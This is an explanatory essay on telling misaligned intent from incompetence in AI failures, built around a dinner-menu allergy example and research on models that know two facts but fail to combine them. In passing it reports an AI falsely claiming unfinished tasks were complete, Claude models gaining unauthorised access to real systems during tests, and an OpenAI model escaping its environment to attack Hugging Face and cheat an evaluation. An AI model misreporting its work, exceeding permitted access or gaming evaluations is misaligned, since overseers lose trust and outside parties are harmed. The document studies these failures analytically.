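# Composition gaps and logical omniscience in judging whether an AI knew better

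## The argument from known facts to bad intent

When a language model does something harmful or unwanted, its developers have to decide what kind of failure it was. A common argument infers the model's intent from what it knew. If the model had the relevant facts, it must have understood what it was doing, and if it understood and did it anyway, something is wrong with its aims. The first step is open to doubt, because language models often know two facts but fail to put them together.

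Suppose a host uses an AI assistant to plan a dinner. If the host asks which guest has an allergy, the assistant will answer that Ruth is allergic to peanuts, and if the host asks what goes into satay sauce, it will mention peanuts. Yet it puts chicken satay on the menu for Ruth.

This could have happened in three ways. The assistant may never have combined the two facts, and so never recognized the danger to Ruth. It may have combined them and disregarded the result, perhaps because satay suited the budget. Or it may not have tried to work out the danger, though it could have done so with a little checking. The menu is the same in each case, so we can't tell from the menu alone which explanation is right.

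Real cases have the same ambiguity. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes how Anthropic's Opus 4.5 would stop partway through large tasks and report that it had finished. When a user asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it immediately answered that it had not. The post treats this as a sign that the model "might know at some level" that the work was incomplete, but leaves open whether that understanding was readily available to it. The user's question may have prompted the model to compare its work with the instructions for the first time.

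### How a model holds facts and combines them

A person who knew both facts about the dinner would rarely miss the connection, but a language model might, because of how it works. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. They hold whatever the model retained from its training text, including the recipe for satay. The prompt is the text the model receives for a particular task, such as the host's request and the guest list. Ruth's allergy would normally come from the prompt, though the weights might also hold it if she were famous.

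The model writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. Each piece takes one forward pass, in which the text so far goes through a fixed number of processing layers to predict the next piece. The model has to find a fact and use it within those layers, but if it writes down a partial result, the next pass can read it. Reasoning written out this way before the answer is called a chain of thought. An assistant that first writes "Ruth can't have peanuts, satay has peanuts" can read both facts when it gets to the menu. If it writes the menu straight away, it has to connect the facts inside the network, which is called latent composition.

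Researchers call each step of fact retrieval in such problems a hop. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question, because answering it requires going from Russ to the spouse and then from the spouse to a birthplace. The spouse, whom the question does not name, is the bridge entity. At the dinner, the bridge entity is the peanut. One hop leads from Ruth to peanuts and another from satay to peanuts, and a request for a menu need not mention peanuts. Experiments have found that many models get both single hops right and still get the two-hop question wrong.

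### Why the label matters

A failure is one of intent if the model was not trying to do what its user or developer wanted, and one of incompetence if it was trying but lacked the knowledge, the inference or the skill. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) draws much the same line, calling an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes the operator likes them is still aligned. So is one that fails to recognise that an action has a particular bad side effect, as in the first explanation of the satay menu. Christiano thought that more knowledge would make such an assistant better at its job but no more aligned, and that fixing errors of this kind would probably take quite different techniques from fixing motives.

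Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, separates the repairs in a similar way. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reserve "misalignment" for harm that an AI system causes knowingly and against its developer's intent. They call it a mistake when the system did not know that harm would follow, as when an AI took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. Mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so the main remedy is a more capable system, helped by safeguards such as an automatic check on each action before it takes effect. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training and, in case that fails, monitoring and access limits that treat the system as an untrusted insider. A host whose assistant failed to connect a dish with a guest's allergy could add a step that compares every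 dish with every allergy. If the assistant made the connection and disregarded it, better inference would not help.

Incompetence failures should become rarer as models improve, but intent failures need not. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives this as the reason for studying intent failures. The aim was to detect problems that would persist, or even get worse, as models became more capable. A developer who mistakes an intent failure for incompetence will wait for an improvement that doesn't come, while one who makes the opposite mistake will retrain a model's motives when it only needed to reason better.

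Some writers use "misalignment" without making this distinction. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies the word whenever a system's behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. Its mundane example is a model that advises someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic, missing the inference that the car has to get there too. Its more worrying example is a model that lies in pursuit of a deeper goal. Under this definition, the satay menu is misaligned whichever explanation is true, so the label doesn't help in choosing a repair.

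Anthropic described the same events differently in two accounts in 2026. On July 30, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The prompts had told the models that they were in a sealed simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet. Forkast reported that the company called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software in which the test ran). In September, Anthropic's alignment assessment of the incidents judged the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope.

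Much of the evidence in Anthropic's assessment concerns what a model knew. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation. The environment offered clear evidence of the real internet, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this, but they were also consistent with having the evidence and never drawing the conclusion. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm. This result is more telling because, at least in the edited version, the model's written reasoning included the possibility of harm.

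The same issue arose again that summer when an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists five questions that outside researchers would most like OpenAI to answer, starting with whether the model knew that OpenAI did not want it to do this. The proposed experiment is to tell the model that researchers will be watching closely. If the model then misbehaves less, that is evidence that it knew.

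### The knew-better test

The knew-better test counts a failure as misaligned intent only if the model could have done what its user wanted and could tell that the user wanted it. It takes its two conditions from an appendix to the Codex paper. There Chen and colleagues consider a model that produces B when its user would rather have had A. They call such a model intent misaligned if two things are true of it:

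- it was capable of producing A, and
- it is capable of telling the cases in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B.

They offer these as sufficient conditions for misalignment. Under the knew-better test, the conditions are also necessary, so a model that fails either one is cleared of bad intent.

Here, a model counts as "capable" of a task if it has even a latent capacity for it. Chen and colleagues give two ways to show this. One is to get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, training it a little further, or using some other technique that draws out an existing ability. The other is to show that the model is capable of a second task that requires the first. They concede in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

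Chen and colleagues gave Codex programming problems preceded by three correct examples, three subtly buggy ones, or none. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned because it could write better code, as the prompts with correct examples showed, and could tell when the user wanted better code. They considered whether the bugs had simply disrupted the model's performance, which would be a failure of robustness, but thought this unlikely to matter much because the training data was full of similar bugs. The evidence that Codex could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because they assumed that a little further training would teach it to detect the instruction and did not report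 testing this.

The definition does not work in general, whether A and B stand for fixed outputs or for properties. If they are fixed outputs, such as two particular programs, the model must be able to produce exactly program A and to tell when the user wants exactly A and when exactly B. Hardly any failure would meet those conditions, however bad the motive. If they are properties, such as "working" and "buggy", users prefer working code other things being equal, but they also want code that is short, clear and easy to maintain. To infer bad intent from a model's poor performance on one of these, someone must also establish that the model could have done better on all of them together and that it understood how the user would trade them off.

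One fix is to define A as the best answer by the user's own standards and B as any worse answer. This removes the ambiguity, but it requires showing that the model could have produced the best answer, which is much harder than showing that it could have avoided a bug. The objection matters little for the satay menu. No host would trade Ruth's safety for a cheaper sauce, so a menu is better overall exactly when it is safe for Ruth.

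The satay case raises a different problem for the test. The assistant is capable of A, because it can plan a dinner without peanuts if the host asks for one. It can also say, if asked, that hosts do not want to serve guests food they are allergic to. If that is enough to show that it can distinguish what the host wants, the assistant meets both conditions even under the first explanation, in which it never connected Ruth with the sauce. To avoid this result, the second condition must require that the assistant could tell the host would reject this menu for this guest. That requires combining the facts, and whether the assistant combined them is what is in dispute.

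The second way of showing capability has a similar weakness. An outside observer can't establish that a model had to do one task in order to do another. A correct result on the second task shows at most that the model computed something from which the answer to the first follows. Counting that as an ability to do the first task credits the model with the consequences of whatever it computes. This comes close to assuming logical omniscience, the knowledge of everything that follows from what one knows. A defender could reply that a model this close to the answer would probably reach it with a little more thought. That may be true, but then the satay menu fits the third explanation, in which the assistant could have worked out the danger and did not.

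### The argument in numbered steps

With these pieces in place, the case for blaming the assistant's intent can be set out as follows.

1. The model knew each of the relevant facts.
2. The facts together entail that the act is harmful.
3. Whoever knows the premises knows what they entail.
4. So the model knew that the act was harmful.
5. A model that knows this, could do otherwise and acts anyway has an intent failure.

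If the assistant could have planned another dish, the satay menu was an intent failure. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The host can try to check premise 1 by asking directly about satay, but that question is a different elicitation condition from a request for a menu. An elicitation condition is the question, prompt or task under which a model's information is or is not available. A right answer under one condition is therefore weaker evidence about the other than it seems.

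Premise 2 is not quite true. Ruth's peanut allergy and the peanuts in satay entail harm only if Ruth eats the satay and her allergy is serious enough to hurt her. These facts are easy to add, and the assistant very likely has them too. But each one adds to what the assistant must combine for premise 3 to be true.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which is a version of closure. Closure is the principle that anyone who knows a set of premises also knows what follows from them. Stated without limits, it implies logical omniscience. A defender of the argument will want a weaker version, perhaps one restricted to obvious consequences. It then matters whether a consequence that is obvious to a person is also obvious to a model.

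One can also reach step 4 without premise 3 by widening what "know" means. Shah and colleagues do something like this. In their usage, a system can "know" a factor behind its output even if it cannot put that factor into words, provided a probe (a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity) could detect it. What the system knows then includes all the information it contains. It certainly contains both facts about the dinner, but it is less clear whether it contains the danger to Ruth when nothing has combined the two. Their treatment of a related case suggests that the system does not know of the danger. They count it as a mistake when an AI designs a compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, even though some of those properties might follow from chemistry that the AI knows.

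Premise 5 applies to an assistant that saw the danger and went ahead, but not to one that could have worked out the danger and never tried. Step 4 is false of the second assistant because it did not know about the danger. If it is to blame for anything, it is for failing to check, and the argument has no premise about when a model ought to have checked.

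## Measuring whether a model knows each fact and still misses the conclusion

The host tests premise 1, that the assistant knew both facts, by asking one question about each. Researchers who study two-hop questions usually do the same, treating a fact as known if the model answers correctly once. Models that pass this check still miss many conclusions. But the check is too easy to pass, so some of those failures come from facts the model never reliably knew.

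### The compositionality gap

The standard measure of these failures is the compositionality gap. It is the share of composite questions that a model gets wrong, among those whose component questions it gets all right:

gap = (questions with all components right but the composite wrong) ÷ (questions with all components right)

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) traces the measure to 2022. That year, Press and colleagues found that models in the GPT-3 family often failed two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts even though they could answer each hop separately.

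*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, on 20 two-hop chains, such as Hamlet to Denmark to Copenhagen. The model answered all 20 first hops and all 20 second hops correctly, but only 12 of the 20 composite questions, so its gap was 8 out of 20, or 40%. With the composite questions reworded, it got 14 right, a gap of 30%. A typical mistake was to stop at the bridge entity and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

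The composition gap is easy to confuse with the drop in accuracy between single questions and composite ones. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions that chain four steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, answering without written reasoning, got about 86% of the first three steps right and 66% of the last, but only 49% of the full questions. If GPT-5.4's errors on the four steps were independent, it would get all four right on only about 42% of the questions, so even a model that combined facts perfectly would show a large drop.

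To separate the two effects, Gu and colleagues looked at the questions whose four steps a model had all answered correctly. Averaged across models, accuracy on these was only about 60%, a gap of about 40%. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the models may have worked out the answer in fewer than half of these cases. But the single steps were multiple choice too, so a model that guessed one correctly would count as knowing it, and a wrong final answer would then look like a failure to combine the steps.

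### Why one right answer is weak evidence

A single right answer doesn't prove that a model knows a fact, because the model may have guessed or its answer may depend on how the question is worded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote several paraphrases of each question, checked that they asked for the same thing, and switched off the randomness in the models' output so that only the wording varied. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording but only 25.0% right in every wording, so about a third of its right answers became wrong in at least one paraphrase. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the corresponding figures were 76.3% and 58.5%.

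Rewording SimpleQA questions led GPT-4.1 to gain right answers on some and lose them on others, so its average accuracy across all the paraphrases was still 37.4%. A developer who looked only at that score would conclude that wording hardly mattered.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, found signs of the same instability inside the network. They recorded a model's internal state just before it answered and measured how far that state moved when they reworded, reformatted or translated the question, or changed its context. Among the items that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly in their original form, it got 83.8% right under changed conditions where its internal state was steadier and 66.3% where it was less steady. A test that asked each question only in its original form would have counted both groups as known.

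A model's recall can also depend on the direction of the question. It may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore count a fact as known only if the model is right more than half the time on each of four questions, with two wordings in each direction. By this standard, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered without written reasoning. They had stored nearly all the facts, since they could supply 95 to 98% of them when given the Wikipedia passage that led up to each one. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts in the direction of the source text and 74% in reverse.

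Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording alone. This finding is compatible with the apparently conflicting results for GPT-4.1 because their test compared the distributions of scores under two styles of wording, and these can match even when the model gets different questions right under each style.

Some researchers defend a much looser standard. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) treats a fact as known if the model gives it in response to at least one reasonable wording, and argues that requiring success on every wording measures robustness instead. Faghih and colleagues likewise take one success on any paraphrase as a sign of latent knowledge. This is sensible for open-ended questions, since a model is unlikely to guess the right name or date. But one success shows only that the model has stored the fact, not that the assistant could retrieve it while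 writing a menu, so premise 1 needs the stricter standard.

Unreliable recall also causes more failures as the number of facts grows. Suppose a model stably recalls each fact 88% of the time, independently of the others. It would then have both of two facts 77% of the time (0.88²) and all of eight facts 36% of the time (0.88⁸). Even with perfect reasoning, it would lack a premise in 23% of two-fact questions and 64% of eight-fact questions. The danger to Ruth depends on at least four facts, including that she will eat the satay and that her allergy is serious. At 88% each, the assistant would have all four only 60% of the time. Independence is a simplification, because a model that knows one fact about a subject probably knows others, which would raise its chance of having all the facts it needs.

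### Checking stability before counting a failure

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) designed a test, which they call a double-gate protocol, that screens out unstable facts before it counts any failure to combine the remaining facts.

1. Break the question into the facts it requires. "What came first, the discovery of penicillin or the end of WWI?" requires two dates.
2. Ask for each fact in four different wordings. Keep the question only if the model gets every fact right in every wording.
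3. Ask each component question on its own, in the form in which the full question uses it. Keep the question only if the model gets them all right.
4. Ask the full question, and count how often the answer is wrong.

The residual composition failure rate is the fraction of questions the model gets wrong among those that have a given number of facts and pass both checks. It has the same form as the compositionality gap, but questions must meet a higher standard to be included in the denominator.

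Yu and colleagues applied this to 390 questions about the dates and order of historical events, each needing between 2 and 11 facts. They tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. These models are far weaker than the leading systems, so the results are a poor guide to how often a leading system would fail. The prompt also allowed up to four sentences of written reasoning, so the failures can't be attributed to latent composition alone.

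Depending on the model, the stability check removed 15 to 44% of the questions for which the usual check had indicated that the model knew the facts. Removing them lowered the models' overall failure rates by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unstable recall explains a minority of the failures.

Three of the models recalled facts about equally well but differed greatly in how well they combined them. The table gives their results on the two-fact questions, on a larger set of short questions, and on a pilot that mixed history with science.

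| Model | Stable recall | Two-fact questions failed | Larger set failed | Mixed pilot failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 0 of 17 (0%) | 0 of 360 (0%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 3 of 25 (12%) | 39 of 360 (11%) | 26 of 98 (27%) |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | 88.0% | 9 of 19 (47%) | 59 of 360 (16%) | 21 of 88 (24%) |

DeepHermes could give both historical dates under every wording, yet it failed nearly half of the two-fact questions. It had no obvious motive to put the dates in the wrong order. These failures match the first explanation of the satay menu.

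The exact figures are less reliable. With 9 failures in 19 questions, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 71%, and a model that fails none of 17 could still have a true failure rate of nearly 20%. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a two-hop test that compares three people instead of two, because a guess between two is right half the time. Against that 50% baseline, DeepHermes did about as well as guessing on the two-fact questions, but Qwen3's 17 right answers in a row can't plausibly be luck. DeepHermes failed only 16% of the larger set, which suggests that its 47% failure rate on the 19 questions overstates its weakness.

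Failure rates rose steeply with the number of facts. Qwen2.5 failed 12% of questions with two facts, 70% with four, 79% with six and 81% with eight. (The last three groups include some longer questions.) But the two-fact questions all asked about pairs of events more than fifty years apart, while many of the longer ones asked the model to put a list in order. Four events can be ordered in 24 ways, and a pair in only two. On questions labelled as needing four facts, Qwen3 failed 13 of 14 when it had to rank events but only 5 of 13 when it had to pick out what came after a given event. It failed 8 of 9 questions of this easier kind at six facts, so the number of facts probably does matter, though these are very few questions.

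Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures from the larger set and the mixed pilot and judged that 28% came from scoring or formatting, with the model's reasoning substantially correct. They also compared their automatic grader with a human on 225 answers, and it accepted only 57% of those the human considered right. They therefore treat the residual rate as an upper limit.

Some of the failures they kept as genuine are doubtful. When asked what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing, Qwen3 named Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight. That correctly answers the question as printed, but it counted as wrong because the answer key had the Cuban Missile Crisis. This example comes from the mixed pilot, whose results are the least reliable of the three. On the larger set, if 28% of the failures were removed, Qwen2.5, DeepHermes and a fourth model, Mistral-7B, would still fail roughly 8 to 12% of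 short questions whose facts they had recalled stably.

### The gap in larger and newer models

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap across a much wider range of model sizes. Each of their tasks chains two steps, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birth year. They showed the model ten worked examples before each new case. On four such tasks, with 100 cases each, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion). For the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The improvement slowed with size, and the instruction-tuned version of the largest Llama did no better than the 70-billion model.

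OpenAI's GPT-4o had a gap of 49%. The gap was smaller in models that reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, and DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in writing first.

Part of this gap may come from the prompts, which gave no instructions. A model that saw *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* paired with 1971 had to work out that the number was the author's year of birth. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a sentence stating the task, the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model came much closer to closing it. Some of the earlier failures probably happened because the model could not tell what the task was. The knew-better test also clears a model of bad intent in those cases, but for misunderstanding the task rather than for failing to combine facts.

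The gap also depends heavily on the task. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it ranged from 20% to 100% across 18 tasks, so a model's average gap is a poor guide to any particular case.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) found large gaps in much bigger open models. The researchers asked models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", with written reasoning switched off. They kept a question only if the model had got each of its facts right. The models correctly answered 37 to 64% of the remaining two-fact questions, a gap of 36 to 63%, and no more than 12% of those with four or more facts. The models did far better when the prompt supplied the facts.

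Neither Khandelwal and Pavlick nor Detkov and colleagues checked whether the models recalled each fact stably, so the gaps they report include some failures of memory. Among the small models, such failures accounted for less than 10 points of the overall failure rate. If the same holds for large models, most of the gap that Detkov and colleagues found is a failure to combine the facts. The tests do not include the strongest models of late 2026, but they show that a very large, recent model can still miss two-fact conclusions when it has to answer immediately.

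### What an evaluator has to check

To establish premise 1 for the satay menu, an evaluator should first list every fact on which the danger depends, even dull ones such as the fact that Ruth will eat from this menu. The evaluator should then ask about each fact in several different wordings, and the assistant should answer all of the questions correctly. Questions about Ruth and questions about satay should be in separate conversations, because asking about both in one would put the two facts together for the assistant. The questions should also be open-ended. If asked "Does satay contain peanuts?", the assistant has an even chance of guessing correctly, and the question mentions peanuts, which the request for a menu did not.

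The questions should run in the direction the task requires. An assistant that picks a dish and then checks its ingredients has to get from satay to peanuts. One that starts from the allergy and looks for dishes to avoid has to get from peanuts to satay, and may fail even if it can list the sauce's ingredients. The evaluator should test both directions with the same version of the model, the same guest list in the prompt, and the same amount of written reasoning as when it planned the dinner.

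If the assistant fails any of these questions, it may not have had that fact when it wrote the menu, so the evaluator can't yet say it knew. If it passes them all, premise 1 is reasonably secure. The evaluator can then give it similar problems in which nothing favours the wrong answer, such as matching other guests with other dishes that all cost the same, and count how often it misses the conflict. An assistant that misses one in ten of these could easily have put satay on Ruth's menu without noticing the danger.

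## Why two known facts may fail to combine

An assistant that can state both facts about the dinner may still miss the danger, because using a fact partway through a calculation is a different task from stating it. To combine two facts in one forward pass, the network has to retrieve the first and use the result to retrieve the second before it runs out of layers. Experiments since 2024 suggest this can fail in at least two ways. The result of the first retrieval, called the bridge entity, may emerge too late, or the layers that receive it may never have learned to use it for retrieval.

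### The order of the layers

To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", the network must first identify John Lennon and then his wife, Yoko Ono. If it identifies Lennon at layer 20 but the fact about his wife is stored at layer 10, it can't use that fact until the next pass, and then only if it has written down Lennon's name. In the dinner example, the network could look up Ruth's allergy and the ingredients of satay in parallel, but it would still need later layers to compare them.

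Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and, for each model, discarded those it could answer from only part of the question, such as "the spouse of *Imagine*". To check whether a model had identified the bridge entity, they copied its internal state at the word "Imagine" into a separate prompt that made the model describe what that state represented. If the description named John Lennon, they concluded that the model had completed the first hop.

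The first hop usually happened in the early layers and the second in later ones. Biran and colleagues then looked at two-hop questions that a model got wrong even though it had answered both single questions correctly. In 41 to 78% of these cases, depending on the model, the model had still identified the bridge entity. The table shows the average layer at which the entity first appeared.

| Model | Number of layers | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
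|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The delay is clear in Llama 3 8B, but in two of the models the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that gave the network more layers to work with. Biran and colleagues took an internal state from a later layer, put it back at an earlier one, and let the pass continue. In up to 66% of the failures, at least one such move produced the right answer. That count is generous because they tried many pairs of layers and needed only one to work. But it suggests that in many of these failures the network had the information it needed and too few layers left to use it.

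In a third to two thirds of the failures, the same decoding method also recovered the correct final answer from the model's internal state at the end of the question. In some of these cases, the model may have reached the answer without producing it. Alternatively, the method may have completed the second hop itself, since the copied state passes through further layers before the model describes it. An investigator who finds a conclusion this way therefore can't assume that it was already in the network when the model answered.

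The hops don't always seem to happen in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied the same method to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions with up to four hops. On the four-hop questions that Llama answered correctly, they could read the final answer at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, but they could not read the first bridge entity, at the point where the question named its subject, until layer 5.6. If the network had worked through the hops in order, the bridge entity would have been readable first.

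Liu and colleagues propose that a model's early layers recall many related facts at once, including some needed for later hops, and that deeper layers then select the answer. On this view, a model that has learned every fact can still fail because the full question triggers only weak recall of the facts for later hops, or because the deeper layers don't select the right answer.

No such inversion appeared on two-hop questions. In Llama, the bridge appeared at about layer 5 and the answer at about layer 10, so the account in *Hopping Too Late* still holds for the simplest case. For longer questions, the inversion is a reason to be careful with right answers as well as wrong ones. If the model recalls an answer because it is associated with the words of the question, it may be right without having combined any facts.

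### Facts learned apart and facts learned together

Real facts are a problem for these experiments because the model may have read the combined answer somewhere. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) instead invented 693 chains of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing.

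They then fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, by training them further on new text. For 450 of the chains, this text included both the single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn how to combine such facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings. They then tested whether the models could answer two-hop questions about those 243 chains.

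The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also found that the two open models gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question, so they weren't leaning towards the right answer. In terms of the satay menu argument, the models knew the premises but not the conclusion.

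Balesni and colleagues tested whether layer order was the whole problem by trying to make Llama 3 8B store the first fact in earlier layers than the second. They trained roughly the first twelve layers on who was married to whom, the next twelve on who came from where, and then all the layers on two-hop questions, and they went through this cycle twice. Two-hop performance without written steps stayed close to chance. They also point out that facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, so bad ordering alone should have left the models with about 50% accuracy.

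In another attempt, researchers rewarded the network during training for representing the bridge entity partway through its layers. The network learned to do this for the chains in its training text but not for new ones, and its two-hop answers did not improve.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the network represents the bridge entity in two forms that don't match. It learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns who Russ is married to, but to start from "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay comes from. A two-hop question requires it to use the output form as an input, which it didn't learn to do from the separate facts. Writing the name down avoids the problem because the model then processes it like any other input word.

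The models did better when the two facts appeared together. If both facts always appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the two-hop questions immediately. It did about as well when a few details about the couple's height and hobbies separated the facts, but adding facts about ten other couples brought its accuracy back down to chance. The model may not be composing the facts at all, since a document that mentions Russ and then Showing allows it to link the two directly. Without fine-tuning, Llama also had some success when the prompt contained both facts mixed in with facts about ten other couples.

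The clearest success came from combining a new fact with an old one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts about invented people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They also tested it on facts such as who created Scala, which it could have learned in pretraining (its original training on a very large body of text). Llama correctly answered over 99% of questions about the new facts, about 65% of those about the old facts, and about 20% of the two-hop questions, which required both, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. No text had linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the facts. If all its correct two-hop answers came from cases where it could recall both facts, it combined them in about 30% of those cases.

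### Whether the model has used the second fact before

A fact from pretraining may help because the model has already had to use it in the middle of a calculation. The evidence comes from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and about 270,000 two-hop examples. Of the facts, 5% appeared in none of those examples. After long training, the network could answer most new two-hop questions in which only the first fact came from that 5%. It almost always failed when the second fact came from that 5%, although it could still state that fact on its own.

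Zhang and colleagues trace this to what the upper layers learn. When the network answers a single-fact question, its lower layers look up the fact and its upper layers only turn the result into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They can do this only for facts that appeared in two-hop training examples. To test this explanation, the researchers blocked the upper layers' access to the earlier part of the question where the fact or the bridge came from. Accuracy hardly changed on single-fact questions but fell to nearly zero on two-hop questions.

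In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure with facts written in ordinary English. They invented 100,000 people, each with a short biography, a friend and an enemy, and trained small models on all the biographies. Some of the people also appeared in text that combined facts across two people, such as someone's friend and that friend's birthday. For people who never appeared in such text, a model could get 97% of single facts right but only about 1% of two-hop questions. For people who did, two-hop accuracy reached 76%, or 78% in a network with a more modern design.

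Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the combined text. It stayed at about 2% when the text always named the person in the middle. When the text left that person unnamed, as the questions did, accuracy rose to 54% with ordinary sentences and 71% with a terse database notation. Using both forms and both styles of writing gave the best result.

Even 76% may overstate how well these models could combine facts, because they got only 1 or 2% of three-hop questions right, no matter which people the questions were about. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the extra text taught the models associations about particular people rather than a general method.

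They also conclude that a model can't combine facts about a person who never appeared in combined text during pretraining. Nadia seems to be a counterexample, because she had appeared only in single facts in Llama's training. But in Karmim's experiment, anyone left out of the combined text had only friends and enemies who were also left out, so the experiment can't show which of the two people mattered. The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that it was the second person, the friend or enemy whose details the upper layers had to look up. Llama's training data probably included a lot of text that referred to Scala indirectly and then gave a fact about it, which would have trained the upper layers to look up such facts. This would explain all three results, though none of the three studies tested it directly.

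If the upper layers can't do the lookups that the lower layers can, one remedy is to make both use the same weights. Zhang and colleagues tried this by running the text through the same set of layers twice (a looped architecture). On real-world facts, the looped networks correctly answered 62 to 79% of the questions whose second fact had never appeared in a two-hop example.

Most of these experiments train the network to predict only the answers, whereas a language model learns to predict every word. A later study, *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), tested training on every word with a synthetic body of text, and its results were less encouraging. A standard network and a looped one both answered almost none of the questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop example. Zhang and Chen's own design passes the bridge entity to the second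 loop as if it were a written word. Two of its three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only on answers. When trained on every word, the design got better at combining the two facts for a while and then got worse, even though it still recalled both.

Practice on composite questions seems to help ordinary models too, but less than it first appears. Yu and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that needed two or four facts. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 70% to 25%, while its recall of the facts changed little. However, they used 120 training questions, the same as the number of two- and four-fact questions in their test, so the model may have been tested on questions it had practised. The gains were smaller on lengths it had not practised, with failure rates falling from 79% to 60% on six-fact questions and from 81% to 74% on eight-fact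 questions.

### When both facts are in the prompt

The host's prompt might contain the satay recipe as well as Ruth's allergy. This should make the facts easier to combine, because the network's layers can read both directly instead of having to retrieve them from its weights. Llama's partial success with the invented couples fits this expectation, but another result from Yu and colleagues seems to contradict it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B problems about fictional families, positions and quantities, with every fact in the prompt. They report that it failed 88.9% of the problems for which it had answered all the component questions correctly.

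Differences between the two tests could explain part of the conflict. The questions about couples always needed two facts, while Yu's problems took several steps and sometimes arithmetic. The estimate is also imprecise because only 36 of the 165 problems qualified.

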